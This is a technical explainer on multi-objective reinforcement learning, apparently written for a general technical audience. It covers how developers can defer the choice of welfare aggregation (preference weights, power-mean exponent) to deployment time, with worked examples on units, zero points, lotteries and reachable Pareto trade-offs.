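# Choosing how to aggregate many people's welfare after an AI policy has been trained

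## Background: many rewards, one policy, and a choice left open

Developers who train an AI system to act for many people must decide how to combine those people's interests, usually before training begins. With methods from a growing body of research, they can postpone that decision. They train the system to accept a runtime setting, a number or short list of numbers that determines how much each person's interests count or how strongly the system favours the worst-off. The deployer, whoever puts the system into use, can then choose the setting and change it without retraining.

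Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward is a number that scores an outcome, and the system's policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action. Textbook problems have one reward, but *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) studies policies that affect several stakeholders, who are people or groups with their own reward functions. One of its examples comes from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that runs mobile health programmes for mothers and children. Participants get weekly automated voice messages, and a policy picks which of them health workers will also telephone, since the workers can call only a limited number each week. One reward function might favour older participants and another those on low incomes.

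A training algorithm can use a single reward to rank any two policies, allowing for ties. When there are several rewards it often can't, because one policy may earn more for one stakeholder and less for another. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) call the resulting ranking a partial ordering in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. To pick a best policy, somebody has to add a rule that turns the list of rewards into one number.

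In most published experiments with language models, the rewards measure qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than any person's welfare. Hayes and colleagues object to treating such objectives as if they were agents with interests of their own, but they accept that a system that cares about several people can treat each person's welfare as an objective. Much of the mathematics is the same in both cases, but trading helpfulness against harmlessness in an experiment does not test a trade between one group of people and another.

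### Turning a list of rewards into one number

The commonest rule is linear scalarisation, a weighted sum. If stakeholder *i* receives total reward $x_i$, the rule scores a policy by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1.$$

The preference weights $w_i$ set how much each reward counts. Suppose the telephone programme serves two groups. Policy A earns 10 for the first group and 2 for the second, while policy B earns 5 for each. If the first group has weight $w$ and the second has $1 - w$, A scores $2 + 8w$ and B always scores 5, so A scores higher when $w$ is above 0.375.

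Economists and computer scientists call a rule that combines the welfare of several people a social welfare function. The power mean is a family of such functions with one adjustable number, the exponent *p*:

$$M_p(x) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The formula needs every $x_i$ to be above zero, and it breaks down at two values of *p*, where its limits take over. At *p* = 0 the power mean is the geometric mean, the *N*-th root of the product of the rewards. At *p* = minus infinity it is the smallest reward on the list. At *p* = 1 it is the ordinary average. For the two policies above the values are:

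| Exponent *p* | Usual name | Policy A (10, 2) | Policy B (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | utilitarian (average) | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 0 | Nash (geometric mean) | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 3.33 | 5.00 |
| −∞ | egalitarian (minimum) | 2.00 | 5.00 |

Lower *p* means more aversion to inequality. Under policy A, a small increase in reward for the group at 2 raises the power mean $5^{1-p}$ times as much as the same increase for the group at 10. That factor is 1 for the average, 5 for the geometric mean and 25 at *p* = −1. The quantity 1 − *p* is the inequality-aversion parameter from the economist Anthony Atkinson's 1970 paper *On the Measurement of Inequality*. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) numbers its welfare functions the same way, with 0 for utilitarian, 1 for Nash and infinity for the minimum.

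Preference weights make particular stakeholders count for more than others. The power mean treats all stakeholders alike, so the score would stay the same if two of them swapped rewards. Its exponent, *p*, controls how much extra a gain counts when it goes to somebody who has little, whoever that happens to be. Equal preference weights give the same ranking as *p* = 1. Kim and colleagues justify the power mean by its axioms. It is known to be the only class of welfare functions that satisfies several standard ones, including monotonicity (a gain for somebody never counts as a loss), symmetry and independence of scale.

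Linear scalarisation still dominates in practice, partly because it works with ordinary training algorithms unchanged. A reinforcement-learning system collects its reward step by step, and a weighted sum of the total rewards equals the total of the weighted sums at each step. A non-linear welfare function of the totals doesn't break down into a sum over steps in the same way. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this by adding the rewards collected so far to what the policy observes, which makes the learning problem larger.

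Some policies can be compared without a welfare function. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. If the example included a policy C that earned 4 for each group, B would dominate it because B is better for both groups, and no sensible rule would choose C. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, so switching from one of them to any other policy can't raise one reward without lowering another. A and B are both on the front, so choosing between them requires a value judgement.

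### Fixing the choice or leaving it open

Developers normally make that judgement before training. They pick a rule and train on it, so the policy they ship embodies one trade-off. For example, *GTAlign* (2025), a method for training language-model assistants, gives one welfare score, *U*, to the user and another, *L*, to the model, and trains on their geometric mean, the square root of *UL*. The paper places this rule in a family with the utilitarian average at one end, and argues for the geometric mean because joint welfare falls to zero if either side gets nothing. The geometric mean corresponds to *p* = 0, so a deployer who prefers *p* = 1 has to train again.

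A specialist is a policy trained for one fixed setting. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) train sets of five specialists as baselines, with the preference weight on the first reward at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. None of them takes a setting as input, so changing the trade-off means loading a different model. A preference-conditioned policy instead takes the preference weights **w** as input, so one network serves every value of **w**. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, writes this policy as π(*a* | *s*, **w**), the probability of action *a* given the situation *s* and the weights **w**.

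In the paper on robots, "weights" means the importance of each reward. Machine-learning researchers also use the word for the trained numbers inside a neural network, as in "interpolating weights" in the subtitle of *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023). Calling the numbers inside the network "parameters" and the importance of each reward "preference weights" avoids the ambiguity. Rame and colleagues' "weight interpolation", which averages the parameters of several networks, is then "parameter interpolation".

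One argument for leaving the choice open is that needs differ and change. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Model for All* that the usual way of training language models on human feedback commits to a single average preference chosen by the developer, although one user may want empathy and another a quick answer. Governments and prices also change. Hayes and colleagues argue that a system prepared for such changes can keep operating through them, while a system with one built-in trade-off needs retraining.

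Training a separate policy for every setting anybody might want does not scale. Rame and colleagues explain that a small change in preference can call for a very different policy, so the grid of settings has to be fine. If preference weights vary in steps of a tenth, the grid has 11 points with two rewards and 286 with four, and each point requires a separate training run.

The remaining argument for choosing the rule after training is that a deployer who can see the outcomes first is less likely to settle for a merely acceptable one, even if the decision is made only once. Developers who fix the rule before training have to guess at its effects. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual workflow as semi-blind: engineers write a reward, train, look at the behaviour, and adjust the reward until the behaviour seems acceptable. Outcomes don't change in proportion to the importance they are given,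 so doubling the reward for electricity output need not double the output. They cite two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second examined the policies that several different rules produced, and some of them beat those of the first.

However, deferring the choice moves responsibility without settling who should hold it. Rame and colleagues object that fixing trade-offs before training shifts the decision to engineers, and Hayes and colleagues say engineers should not have that power. In the example Hayes and colleagues favour, a water reservoir, the decision would pass to a local council or a government that answers to farmers and to people living on the shore. Not every deployer is accountable in this way. A company that runs a chatbot or a benefits system may have its own interests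 in the trade-off, and a runtime setting lets it change the balance among stakeholders quietly and without retraining. The choice is also difficult for a well-meaning deployer, because, as Kim and colleagues note, small changes in *p* can lead to dramatically different policies. In the telephone example, the power mean prefers B at *p* = 0.34 but A at *p* = 0.36, and the second group gets 2 under A instead of 5 under B.

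The setting may also not have the effect its label suggests. He and colleagues give a toy case in which a fisherman can catch fish or gather wood. They trained separate policies on weighted sums with preference weights from 0.1 to 0.9, and one of the two rewards dominated the results. A deployer who took 0.6 to mean roughly 60 per cent wood would have been wrong. Each policy was trained with a fixed weight, so the mismatch came from the weighted sum itself, not from training one model to handle many settings. Training one model that way adds a further risk. de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, trained a preference-conditioned policy on the game Snake and found that it earned less of one reward as the weight on that reward increased. They also found that a policy can score well on the usual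 quality measures even when it ignores its setting altogether.

A runtime setting is also limited to rebalancing the rewards that developers defined before training. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic-control system with one reward for low pollution across a district, where maps later show high pollution around a school. Changing the weight on the district-wide reward can't target the school, so the developers have to split the reward in two and train again. Hayes and colleagues themselves recommend training a single policy when everyone agrees on the trade-off in advance and expects to keep agreeing. There is a good case for deferring the choice when preferences are unknown or unstable, provided that the deployer has a claim to decide and the setting works.

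### From changing preferences to steerable language models

The idea is about two decades old. Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner whose preference weights vary over time. Their method stored a small number of policies, picked a suitable one whenever the weights changed, and improved it from there, because a few good policies may cover infinitely many settings. It worked on small problems such as network routing, but it relied on tables of values, which are impractical for inputs such as camera images. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the tables with one neural network that takes the preference weights as an input, and tested it on a simulated mine where the prices of two ores fluctuate. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized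 Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, trained a single network over all linear preferences, then adapted it in a later phase to a preference that a person states or the system infers. In 2023, Rame and colleagues applied the idea to language models by fine-tuning one copy of a model for each reward and averaging the copies' parameters in whatever proportion the user wanted. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies later methods by where the preference enters: Personalized Soups and Rewards-in-Context put it in the prompt, while Panacea and Conditional Language Policy, both from 2024, build it into the model's parameters. In November 2026, Karouzos and Aletras added LambdaMix, which trains a small set of extra parameters for each reward, all in one run, and mixes them according to the preference weights. All of these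 systems take preference weights or something close to them. Work on the exponent is more recent, and there is much less of it. Kim and colleagues compute a short menu of policies that covers every *p* from minus infinity to 1.

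## Deciding what the setting means and which trade-offs it can reach

Which policy a deployer gets by setting *p* to 0 depends on decisions that developers make before training. They decide whose welfare each reward measures, what units it comes in and where its zero lies. They also decide how the welfare function treats chance and whether the system may mix policies. In a small example, policy A earns 10 for group 1 and 1 for group 2, written (10, 1), and policy B earns (4, 4). A has the higher average, 5.5 against 4. B has the higher minimum and the higher geometric mean, since √(10 × 1) is about 3.16 and √(4 × 4) is 4. Setting *p* to 0 ranks policies by geometric mean, so B ranks higher, but changing one of those decisions could change the result.

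### Whose rewards they are

Suppose the two numbers measured the helpfulness and harmlessness of an answer instead of the welfare of two groups. Answer A would be very helpful but rather harmful, and answer B would be middling on both. B would still have the higher geometric mean, but *p* would no longer represent aversion to inequality between people, because a gap between an answer's two scores does not in itself make anyone badly off.

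*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes multi-objective benchmarks, which can score any objectives, from "jury-pluralistic" ones, which give a separate score for each member of a chosen jury and combine the scores with a welfare function. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the jury version to reinforcement learning by giving each stakeholder their own reward function.

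To treat qualities as welfare, a developer needs a rule that turns an answer's qualities into a benefit for each person. Suppose group 1 puts a preference weight of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness, and group 2 does the reverse. Answer A is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 to group 1 and 1.9 to group 2, while B is worth 4 to each. The geometric mean over people is higher for A, at 4.16, than for B, at 4. With the same exponent, a developer would choose B when aggregating over qualities but A when aggregating over people. The rule also has to cover people who never see the answer, since the person harmed may not be the one who asked for help.

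Many language-model projects instead aim to give each user the balance of qualities that user likes. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) examines when one model can satisfy two objectives jointly in that setting and when the two need an adjustable trade-off. The deployer of a system that adapts to each user doesn't need a welfare function, because users don't have to share one answer.

Even rewards that refer to people can be ambiguous. Kim and colleagues allow their stakeholders to be demographic groups, stakeholders in a company or "abstract differences in values or preferences". In their telephone programme, for example, the reward that favours older participants reflects a planner's priority and may not measure how well those participants do. A low *p* over such rewards protects the least satisfied priority, which may not be that of the most neglected person.

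How people are divided into groups also affects the result. If group 1 is split into two groups with identical rewards, A becomes (10, 10, 1) and B becomes (4, 4, 4). The geometric mean of A is now the cube root of 100, about 4.64, compared with 4 for B, so A wins at *p* = 0 although no person's reward has changed. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) take the list of parties and the importance of each as given.

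Developers can also lose information about the groups before any setting exists. They commonly learn a reward from raters' choices between pairs of answers. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person prefers one option to another with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is the difference between the two rewards. With the rewards in the example, the model predicts that members of group 1 would prefer A in 99.8 per cent of comparisons, and members of group 2 would prefer B in 95.3 per cent. Suppose a developer collects equally many comparisons from each group and discards the group labels. A then wins 52.2 per cent of them, and a single reward model fitted to the pooled data puts A ahead by only 0.09. The fitted reward shows near indifference even though the groups disagree sharply, and a deployer cannot rebalance the groups afterwards because only one reward is left.

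*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a pooled score already contains a rule for combining people's preferences, set by the sampling scheme, the model of the raters and the loss function. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Bradley–Terry learning behaves like the Borda count, a voting method in which an option earns a point for each alternative that a voter ranks below it. Zhong and colleagues give an example of what pooling can hide. Half the population rates three options 1, ½ and 0, and the other half rates them 0, ½ and 1. The pooled comparisons show a three-way tie, but if the developer keeps the two halves separate, both the geometric mean and the minimum of their ratings select the middle option.

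*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest language-model experiment with real stakeholders. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 small groups, who wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A model with 70 billion parameters drafted 16 candidate consensus statements from a group's opinions. A second model predicted how far each member would agree with each candidate, and a welfare function over those predictions picked the statement to show. The welfare function is used only at this last step, so a deployer can change its exponent, which sets the degree of inequality aversion, without retraining. Because the rewards were people's own predicted agreement, the exponent did represent aversion to inequality between people. But when Bakker and colleagues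 compared welfare functions in a separate evaluation with human participants, they found no reliable difference in average or minimum agreement. Perhaps 16 drafts by one model from the same few opinions leave little to trade off, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

### Units and the zero point

Now go back to the two groups and add 10 to every reward. A becomes (20, 11) and B becomes (14, 14). The geometric means are 14.83 and 14, so A wins. In general, adding a constant *c* makes A win at *p* = 0 when

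$$(10 + c)(1 + c) > (4 + c)^2.$$

The *c*² terms cancel and leave 10 + 11*c* > 16 + 8*c*, which holds for any *c* above 2.

This matters because rewards learned from comparisons have no natural zero. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards, so a constant added to both cancels out, and no amount of comparison data can reveal it. Zhong and colleagues add one fixed constant to every reward, large enough to keep all the values positive, as the power mean requires. They note that a different constant may lead to a different welfare-maximising policy, and that all their guarantees are conditional on the constant they fixed.

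A large constant also weakens the effect of the exponent. As *c* grows, the gaps between people shrink relative to the totals, and the power mean for any finite *p* ends up ranking policies as the average does. A deployer could then move *p* from 1 to 0 and see no change, even if training had gone perfectly.

The choice of units causes a separate problem. Suppose the developer measures group 2's rewards in units one-tenth as large, so that every number for group 2 is ten times larger. The table gives the scores of A and B under both changes.

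| Rewards | Average (*p* = 1) | Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | Minimum (*p* = −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given: A (10, 1), B (4, 4) | A wins, 5.5 to 4 | B wins, 4 to 3.16 | B wins, 4 to 1 |
| 10 added to every reward | A wins, 15.5 to 14 | A wins, 14.83 to 14 | B wins, 14 to 11 |
| Group 2's rewards times 10 | B wins, 22 to 10 | B wins, 12.65 to 10 | A wins, 10 to 4 |

The average gives the same ranking after the change of zero but not after the change of units, and the geometric mean does the opposite. Zhong and colleagues set out the general result that, within the power-mean family, only the geometric mean always keeps its ranking when one person's rewards are rescaled, and only the average always keeps its ranking when one person's zero is shifted. The minimum keeps its ranking in the second row only because both groups' rewards moved by the same amount. If a developer added 10 to group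 2's rewards alone, A would have the higher minimum, 10 against 4. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends the geometric mean partly because developers then don't have to tune the relative scales of the rewards, but the ranking still depends on where they set each zero.

Some welfare functions outside the family make the opposite bargain. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, combine rewards with an exponential formula:

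$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is person *i*'s reward. The formula gives the average at α = 0 and approaches the minimum as α falls towards minus infinity, so α works much like *p*. Adding 10 to every reward adds 10 to every score, so the ranking doesn't change. At α = −1, A scores 1.69 and B scores 4. But if the developer divides every reward by 10, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.40, so the choice changes from B to A. With the power mean, the choice would have stayed the same, because the division changes all the rewards in the same proportion.

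A developer who wants to keep the geometric mean can set each person's zero at a baseline and multiply people's gains over it. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) uses the welfare each person could expect from a random assignment as the baseline, and scores any allocation that leaves somebody below that level as zero. If a developer changes one person's units or zero, the baseline changes with them, so the ranking stays the same. The remaining difficulty is choosing the baseline. In the example, a fair coin toss between A and B gives the groups (7, 2.5) on average. No mixture of A and B improves on that for both groups, so this baseline gives every available option a score of zero.

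A more informative baseline is what each group would get with no programme. If both groups would get 0, the products of the gains are 10 for A and 16 for B, so B wins. If group 1 would get 3.5 anyway and group 2 would get nothing, A's product is 6.5 × 1 = 6.5 and B's is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so A wins. These baselines lead to opposite choices, but a deployer can at least find out which is true. Other adjustments don't correspond to a fact the deployer could check. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) scales its estimated utilities up to a minimum of 1 so that it can use the geometric mean. Multiplying each person's numbers by a constant doesn't affect which option wins, but adding a constant moves the zero and can change the choice.

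Another common remedy is to stretch each person's rewards to run from 0, for the worst policy available to that person, to 1, for the best. If A and B are the only policies, A becomes (1, 0) and B becomes (0, 1). The averages now tie because stretching discards the fact that group 1 gains 6 from A while group 2 loses only 3. The scores also depend on policies that nobody will choose. Adding a third policy worth (1, 5) changes B's stretched rewards to (0.33, 0.75), which average 0.54, while A and the new policy both average 0.5.

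Whether losing the 6 and the 3 matters depends on whether they were ever comparable. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) argue in *Policy Aggregation* that such numbers usually aren't. An observer can infer a reward function from a person's optimal behaviour, but the same function with different units or a different zero point would explain that behaviour equally well. They add that economists and moral philosophers have long doubted that welfare can be compared between people, because there is no universal scale. They therefore use voting rules that need only each person's ranking of policies, and measure how high a policy ranks by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. This removes the arbitrary units, but also all information about how strongly people feel. When the options are mixtures of A and B, their version of the Borda count ties every mixture, because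 any change that raises the mixture's rank for group 1 lowers it equally for group 2.

The power mean requires comparisons of this kind. A deployer who sets *p* = 0 accepts that doubling one group's reward makes up for halving another's, which makes sense only if ratios of rewards are meaningful. Bakker and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that their participants' agreement scores are comparable. They trained their reward model on pairs of statements rated by the same person, which did not determine the zero point of each person's score. Rewards learned from comparisons do have a unit of a sort, but it reflects how consistently people answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a group that answers inconsistently gets smaller reward gaps than a group that cares equally but answers consistently.

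Rewards are easier to compare when they measure something physical. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on disaster relief, each cluster of neighbourhoods has a reward built from fractions of need and of aid, so all clusters share a scale with a visible zero. Saying that the same fraction matters equally to a rich cluster and a poor one is still a judgement, but people outside the project can see and dispute it.

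### Welfare of expected rewards, or expected welfare

Now suppose the system draws lots once, at the start, and follows A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. Group 1's expected welfare is (10 + 4 + 4)/3 = 6, and group 2's is (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. There are two ways to apply the geometric mean to this lottery.

One way is to average first and take the welfare of the expected rewards, which gives √(6 × 3) = √18, or about 4.24. The other is to take the welfare of each possible result and then average. A scores 3.16 and B scores 4, so the lottery scores 3.16/3 + 2 × 4/3, or about 3.72. B on its own scores 4 either way. With *p* set to 0 in both cases, a system trained on the welfare of expected rewards therefore prefers the lottery to B, while one trained on expected welfare prefers B.

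Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the welfare of expected rewards "scalarised expected returns" (SER) and expected welfare "expected scalarised returns" (ESR). *AETDICE* (2026) attributes the difference to the order of operations, since applying a non-linear welfare function before or after averaging can give different results. The order doesn't matter for a weighted sum, and at *p* = 1 the lottery scores 4.5 either way. A developer who has only used linear preference weights may therefore never have had to choose between SER and ESR.

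The geometric mean also has a special case. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) shows that when people's outcomes are independent, the expected product of their utilities equals the product of their expected utilities. In the example, the outcomes are far from independent, since group 1 gets 10 exactly when group 2 gets 1. The product of the expected utilities is 18, while the expected product is 10/3 + 2 × 16/3 = 14. This kind of dependence is normal when one policy allocates a limited resource among several groups.

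Both approaches have awkward consequences. Suppose a fair coin decides between A and its mirror image, a policy that earns (1, 10), so that each group's expected reward is 5.5. At *p* = 0 the coin toss scores 5.5 on the welfare of expected rewards and 3.16 on expected welfare, against 4 for B. A system that maximises expected welfare would choose B, although both groups have higher expected rewards from the coin toss. It also scores the coin toss the same as A, even though A gives group 2 no chance of the larger reward. A system that maximises the welfare of expected rewards would toss the coin. But either result scores 3.16, below B's 4, so by its own welfare function the deployer should want to switch to B after the toss.

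The same distinction applies to the minimum. In the coin toss, the smallest expected reward is 5.5, but the expected value of the smallest reward is 1. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), which studies where to place a shared facility, contrasts any person's largest expected cost with the expected value of the largest cost.

Welfare economists have argued about this for decades. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) favours averaging the "equally-distributed equivalent" across possible outcomes. This is the level of well-being that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everybody had it. The power mean is already an equally-distributed equivalent, because it returns 4 when everyone has 4, so Fleurbaey's criterion amounts to expected welfare. His argument is clearest when chance decides only who gets what. The coin toss is certain to leave one group with 10 and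 the other with 1, so on this view the deployer knows the final distribution in advance and should judge that distribution.

Societies do sometimes accept equal chances in place of equal results. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) cites randomised medical trials as the notable case, where patients have the same chance of each treatment but receive different ones. Medical ethics permits this only while nobody can tell which treatment is better, so a deployer who knows that A will leave group 2 with 1 can't use that justification.

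A more practical test is how often people face the draw. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a company that processes many videos a day, and so cares about average performance, with a patient who undergoes a treatment once and cares about that one result. The lottery between A and B looks quite different if the same two groups face it every week. The system could even replace the lottery with a schedule that runs A in one week and B in the next two. After three weeks the groups have 18 and 9, or 6 and 3 a week, and the welfare of those averages is 4.24 with certainty. If a developer instead scores each week separately and averages the scores, the result is 3.72 again. The developer therefore has to decide over what period a good week can make up for a bad one, given that a family that misses a month's rent may be unable to wait.

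Mertens and colleagues point out that several time periods can matter at once. In their example, three workers share three tasks involving toxic substances. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity times one minus the worker's skill, plus noise. The most toxic task gives the most skilled worker a dose of 17.5 and the other two 28 and 56. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day and around 400 in a month. Without the noise, the most skilled worker can safely do this task on any one day, but doing it for 30 days adds up to a dose of 525. If the employer rotates the task to reduce that total, another worker gets more than 25 in a day. A welfare function applied only to daily doses, or only to monthly totals, will miss one of these harms, and Mertens and colleagues know of no method that handles all the timescales together.

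Published systems differ on whether they apply the welfare function before or after taking the expectation. Zhong and colleagues apply it to each party's expected reward. Park and colleagues combine the parties' rewards for each response and then take the expectation. Kim and colleagues' method accepts either order, and their experiments used expected welfare for a simulated taxi service and the welfare of expected rewards for disaster relief and the telephone programme. A deployer who receives a model with an adjustable *p* needs to know which order its developers intended.

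### Which trade-offs a setting can reach

In the example, a deployer can vary the preference weights continuously, but the system's choice changes at only one point. If group 1 has weight *w*, A scores 10*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + 9*w*, and B scores 4 for any *w*. They tie at *w* = 1/3, and the system picks B below that and A above it. Raising *w* from 0.33 to 0.34 therefore lowers group 2's welfare from 4 to 1, and raising it further, even to 1, has no effect.

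Allowing mixtures doesn't smooth the jump. If the system follows A with probability *q*, the groups can expect 4 + 6*q* and 4 − 3*q*, and the weighted sum is

$$w(4 + 6q) + (1 - w)(4 - 3q) = 4 + q(9w - 3).$$

When *w* is above 1/3, the bracket is positive and the best *q* is 1. When *w* is below 1/3, the best *q* is 0. At exactly 1/3, the bracket is zero and every mixture scores 4, so the training algorithm could return any of them. A deployer who wants the outcome (6, 3) therefore can't choose a weight that guarantees it.

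The exponent behaves differently when welfare means the welfare of expected rewards. The power mean is highest where a small increase in *q* no longer raises it. For *p* below 1 that happens when

$$6\,(4 + 6q)^{p-1} = 3\,(4 - 3q)^{p-1}.$$

Rearranged, this means that group 1's expected reward is $2^{1/(1-p)}$ times group 2's. At *p* = 0 the ratio is 2, which gives *q* = 1/3 and the outcome (6, 3), so the lottery with a score of 4.24 is the best available. The ratio can't rise above 10, because that is what A gives on its own. It reaches 10 when $1 - p = \log_{10} 2 \approx 0.301$, which puts *p* at about 0.70. Above that value the system picks A alone, and at every finite *p* below it the system picks a mixture.

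| Exponent *p* | Best probability of A | Expected rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (10, 1) |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | (8, 2) |
| 0 | 0.33 | (6, 3) |
| −1 | 0.16 | (4.97, 3.51) |
| −∞ | 0 | (4, 4) |

All the mixtures in this table tie at one preference weight, 1/3. This can mislead anyone who tries to set an exponent by converting it into preference weights, because exponents of 0.5 and −1 convert to the same pair of weights.

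If the developer rules out mixing, the exponent becomes a switch as well. A and B tie when the power mean of (10, 1) equals 4, or

$$\frac{10^p + 1}{2} = 4^p.$$

The equation holds trivially at *p* = 0, where the geometric mean replaces the formula. The relevant solution is near *p* = 0.365, where 10^*p* is about 2.317 and 4^*p* about 1.659, so the two sides agree. B wins below this value and A wins above it. The switch happens at the same value when mixing is allowed but the system maximises expected welfare, because a lottery's score is then an average of the scores of A and B and cannot exceed the higher one. The switch also depends on the zero point. If the developer had added 10 to every reward, it would happen near *p* = −1.33.

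These patterns also hold for more than two policies. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) explains that when a system may act at random, the expected rewards it can achieve form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. Every point on the Pareto front is then among the best for some set of preference weights. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the optimum for any weighted sum is attained at a corner, while points along an edge require mixing. A policy can reach any point on an edge between two neighbouring corners by acting at random in at most one situation.

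*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) describes three practical problems with weighted sums. The target outcome for a given set of weights can be ambiguous, the policy's behaviour can switch abruptly as the weights change, and the outcomes tend to cluster at the extremes. The paper replaces the weighted sum with smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, a non-linear score under which each set of positive weights has exactly one best outcome.

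When the system must act deterministically, some policies on the Pareto front are not the best for any preference weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) distinguishes the Pareto front from the convex hull, the smaller set of policies that are best for some weighted sum. Suppose the example also includes a policy C that earns (7, 2.4). Neither A nor B dominates C, and without mixing, its geometric mean of 4.10 is the highest of the three. But a deployer who can set only preference weights can never select C, because its weighted sum of 2.4 + 4.6*w* beats B only when *w* is above 0.348 and beats A only when *w* is below 0.318. If the system may mix policies, the deployer doesn't need C, because an even lottery between A and B gives (7, 2.5) in expectation.

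The class of policies a developer permits helps determine what a runtime setting can do. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) therefore examines separately for each class whether scalarisation can find every Pareto-optimal policy in it. Zhong and colleagues restrict their welfare results to deterministic policies, and their guarantees compare the trained policy with the best deterministic one. Deterministic policies can still approximate a mixture, because the expected rewards are averages over many prompts. A model can favour one party on some prompts and the other party on the rest, without randomising. A developer who forbids mixing because people should not be subject to a lottery would have to forbid this approximation separately.

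Experiments have found the same gaps, though their rewards measured task objectives and not people's welfare. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested learning methods in small simulated worlds. With 11 settings of the preference weights, linear scalarisation struggled to find solutions in the dented parts of the front. Chebyshev scalarisation, which uses a non-linear score, found several of them but not the whole front. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated options instead of reducing them to one score, found most of the solutions. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for preference-conditioned policies, also found weighted sums ineffective on fronts of this shape. Training more thoroughly or trying a finer grid of weights won't close these gaps, because the missing policies are not optimal for any weights the deployer could enter.

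## Training one policy that takes preference weights as input

The most direct way to train a policy to follow preference weights is to vary the weights throughout training and give them to the policy as input. Researchers have tested this mainly in games and simulated robots, with rewards for things like speed and energy use rather than people's welfare.

### The training loop

Most of these systems contain two neural networks. The policy network picks actions, and a value network, usually called the critic, predicts how much reward the policy will go on to collect. de las Heras Molins and colleagues describe a typical loop:

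1. The algorithm draws preference weights **w** at random and keeps them for one episode, meaning one complete run of the task.
2. The policy receives **w** along with each observation, and acts.
3. The environment returns a list of rewards at every step. The critic, which also receives **w**, predicts the future total of each reward separately.
4. The algorithm compares what the policy collected with what the critic predicted. The differences are called advantages, and there is one for each reward.
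5. The algorithm multiplies each advantage by its preference weight and adds the results. It then changes the policy's parameters so that actions with a positive sum become more likely and actions with a negative sum become less likely.

Suppose an action has an advantage of +3 on one reward and −2 on the other. Under preference weights **w** = (0.6, 0.4), the weighted sum is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so the policy learns to take the action more often. Under **w** = (0.3, 0.7), it is 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5, so the policy learns to avoid the action. One network can learn both behaviors because it takes **w** as input.

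The critic needs **w** as an input even though its predictions are unweighted. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the policy behaves differently under different preference weights, so it reaches different situations and collects different amounts of each reward. A critic without **w** could only predict an average over those behaviours.

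The way the algorithm draws **w** also affects the result. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Terekhov and Gulcehre, 2024) draws it uniformly and maximises the average weighted reward over the draws. The distribution matters only when the network can't behave optimally at every setting, because training then has to trade performance at some settings for performance at others, and the best trade-off depends on which settings are drawn most often. *One Policy, Many Styles* uses a distribution that favours settings in which one reward dominates. A deployer who expects to use nearly even weights might want a distribution that favours those instead.

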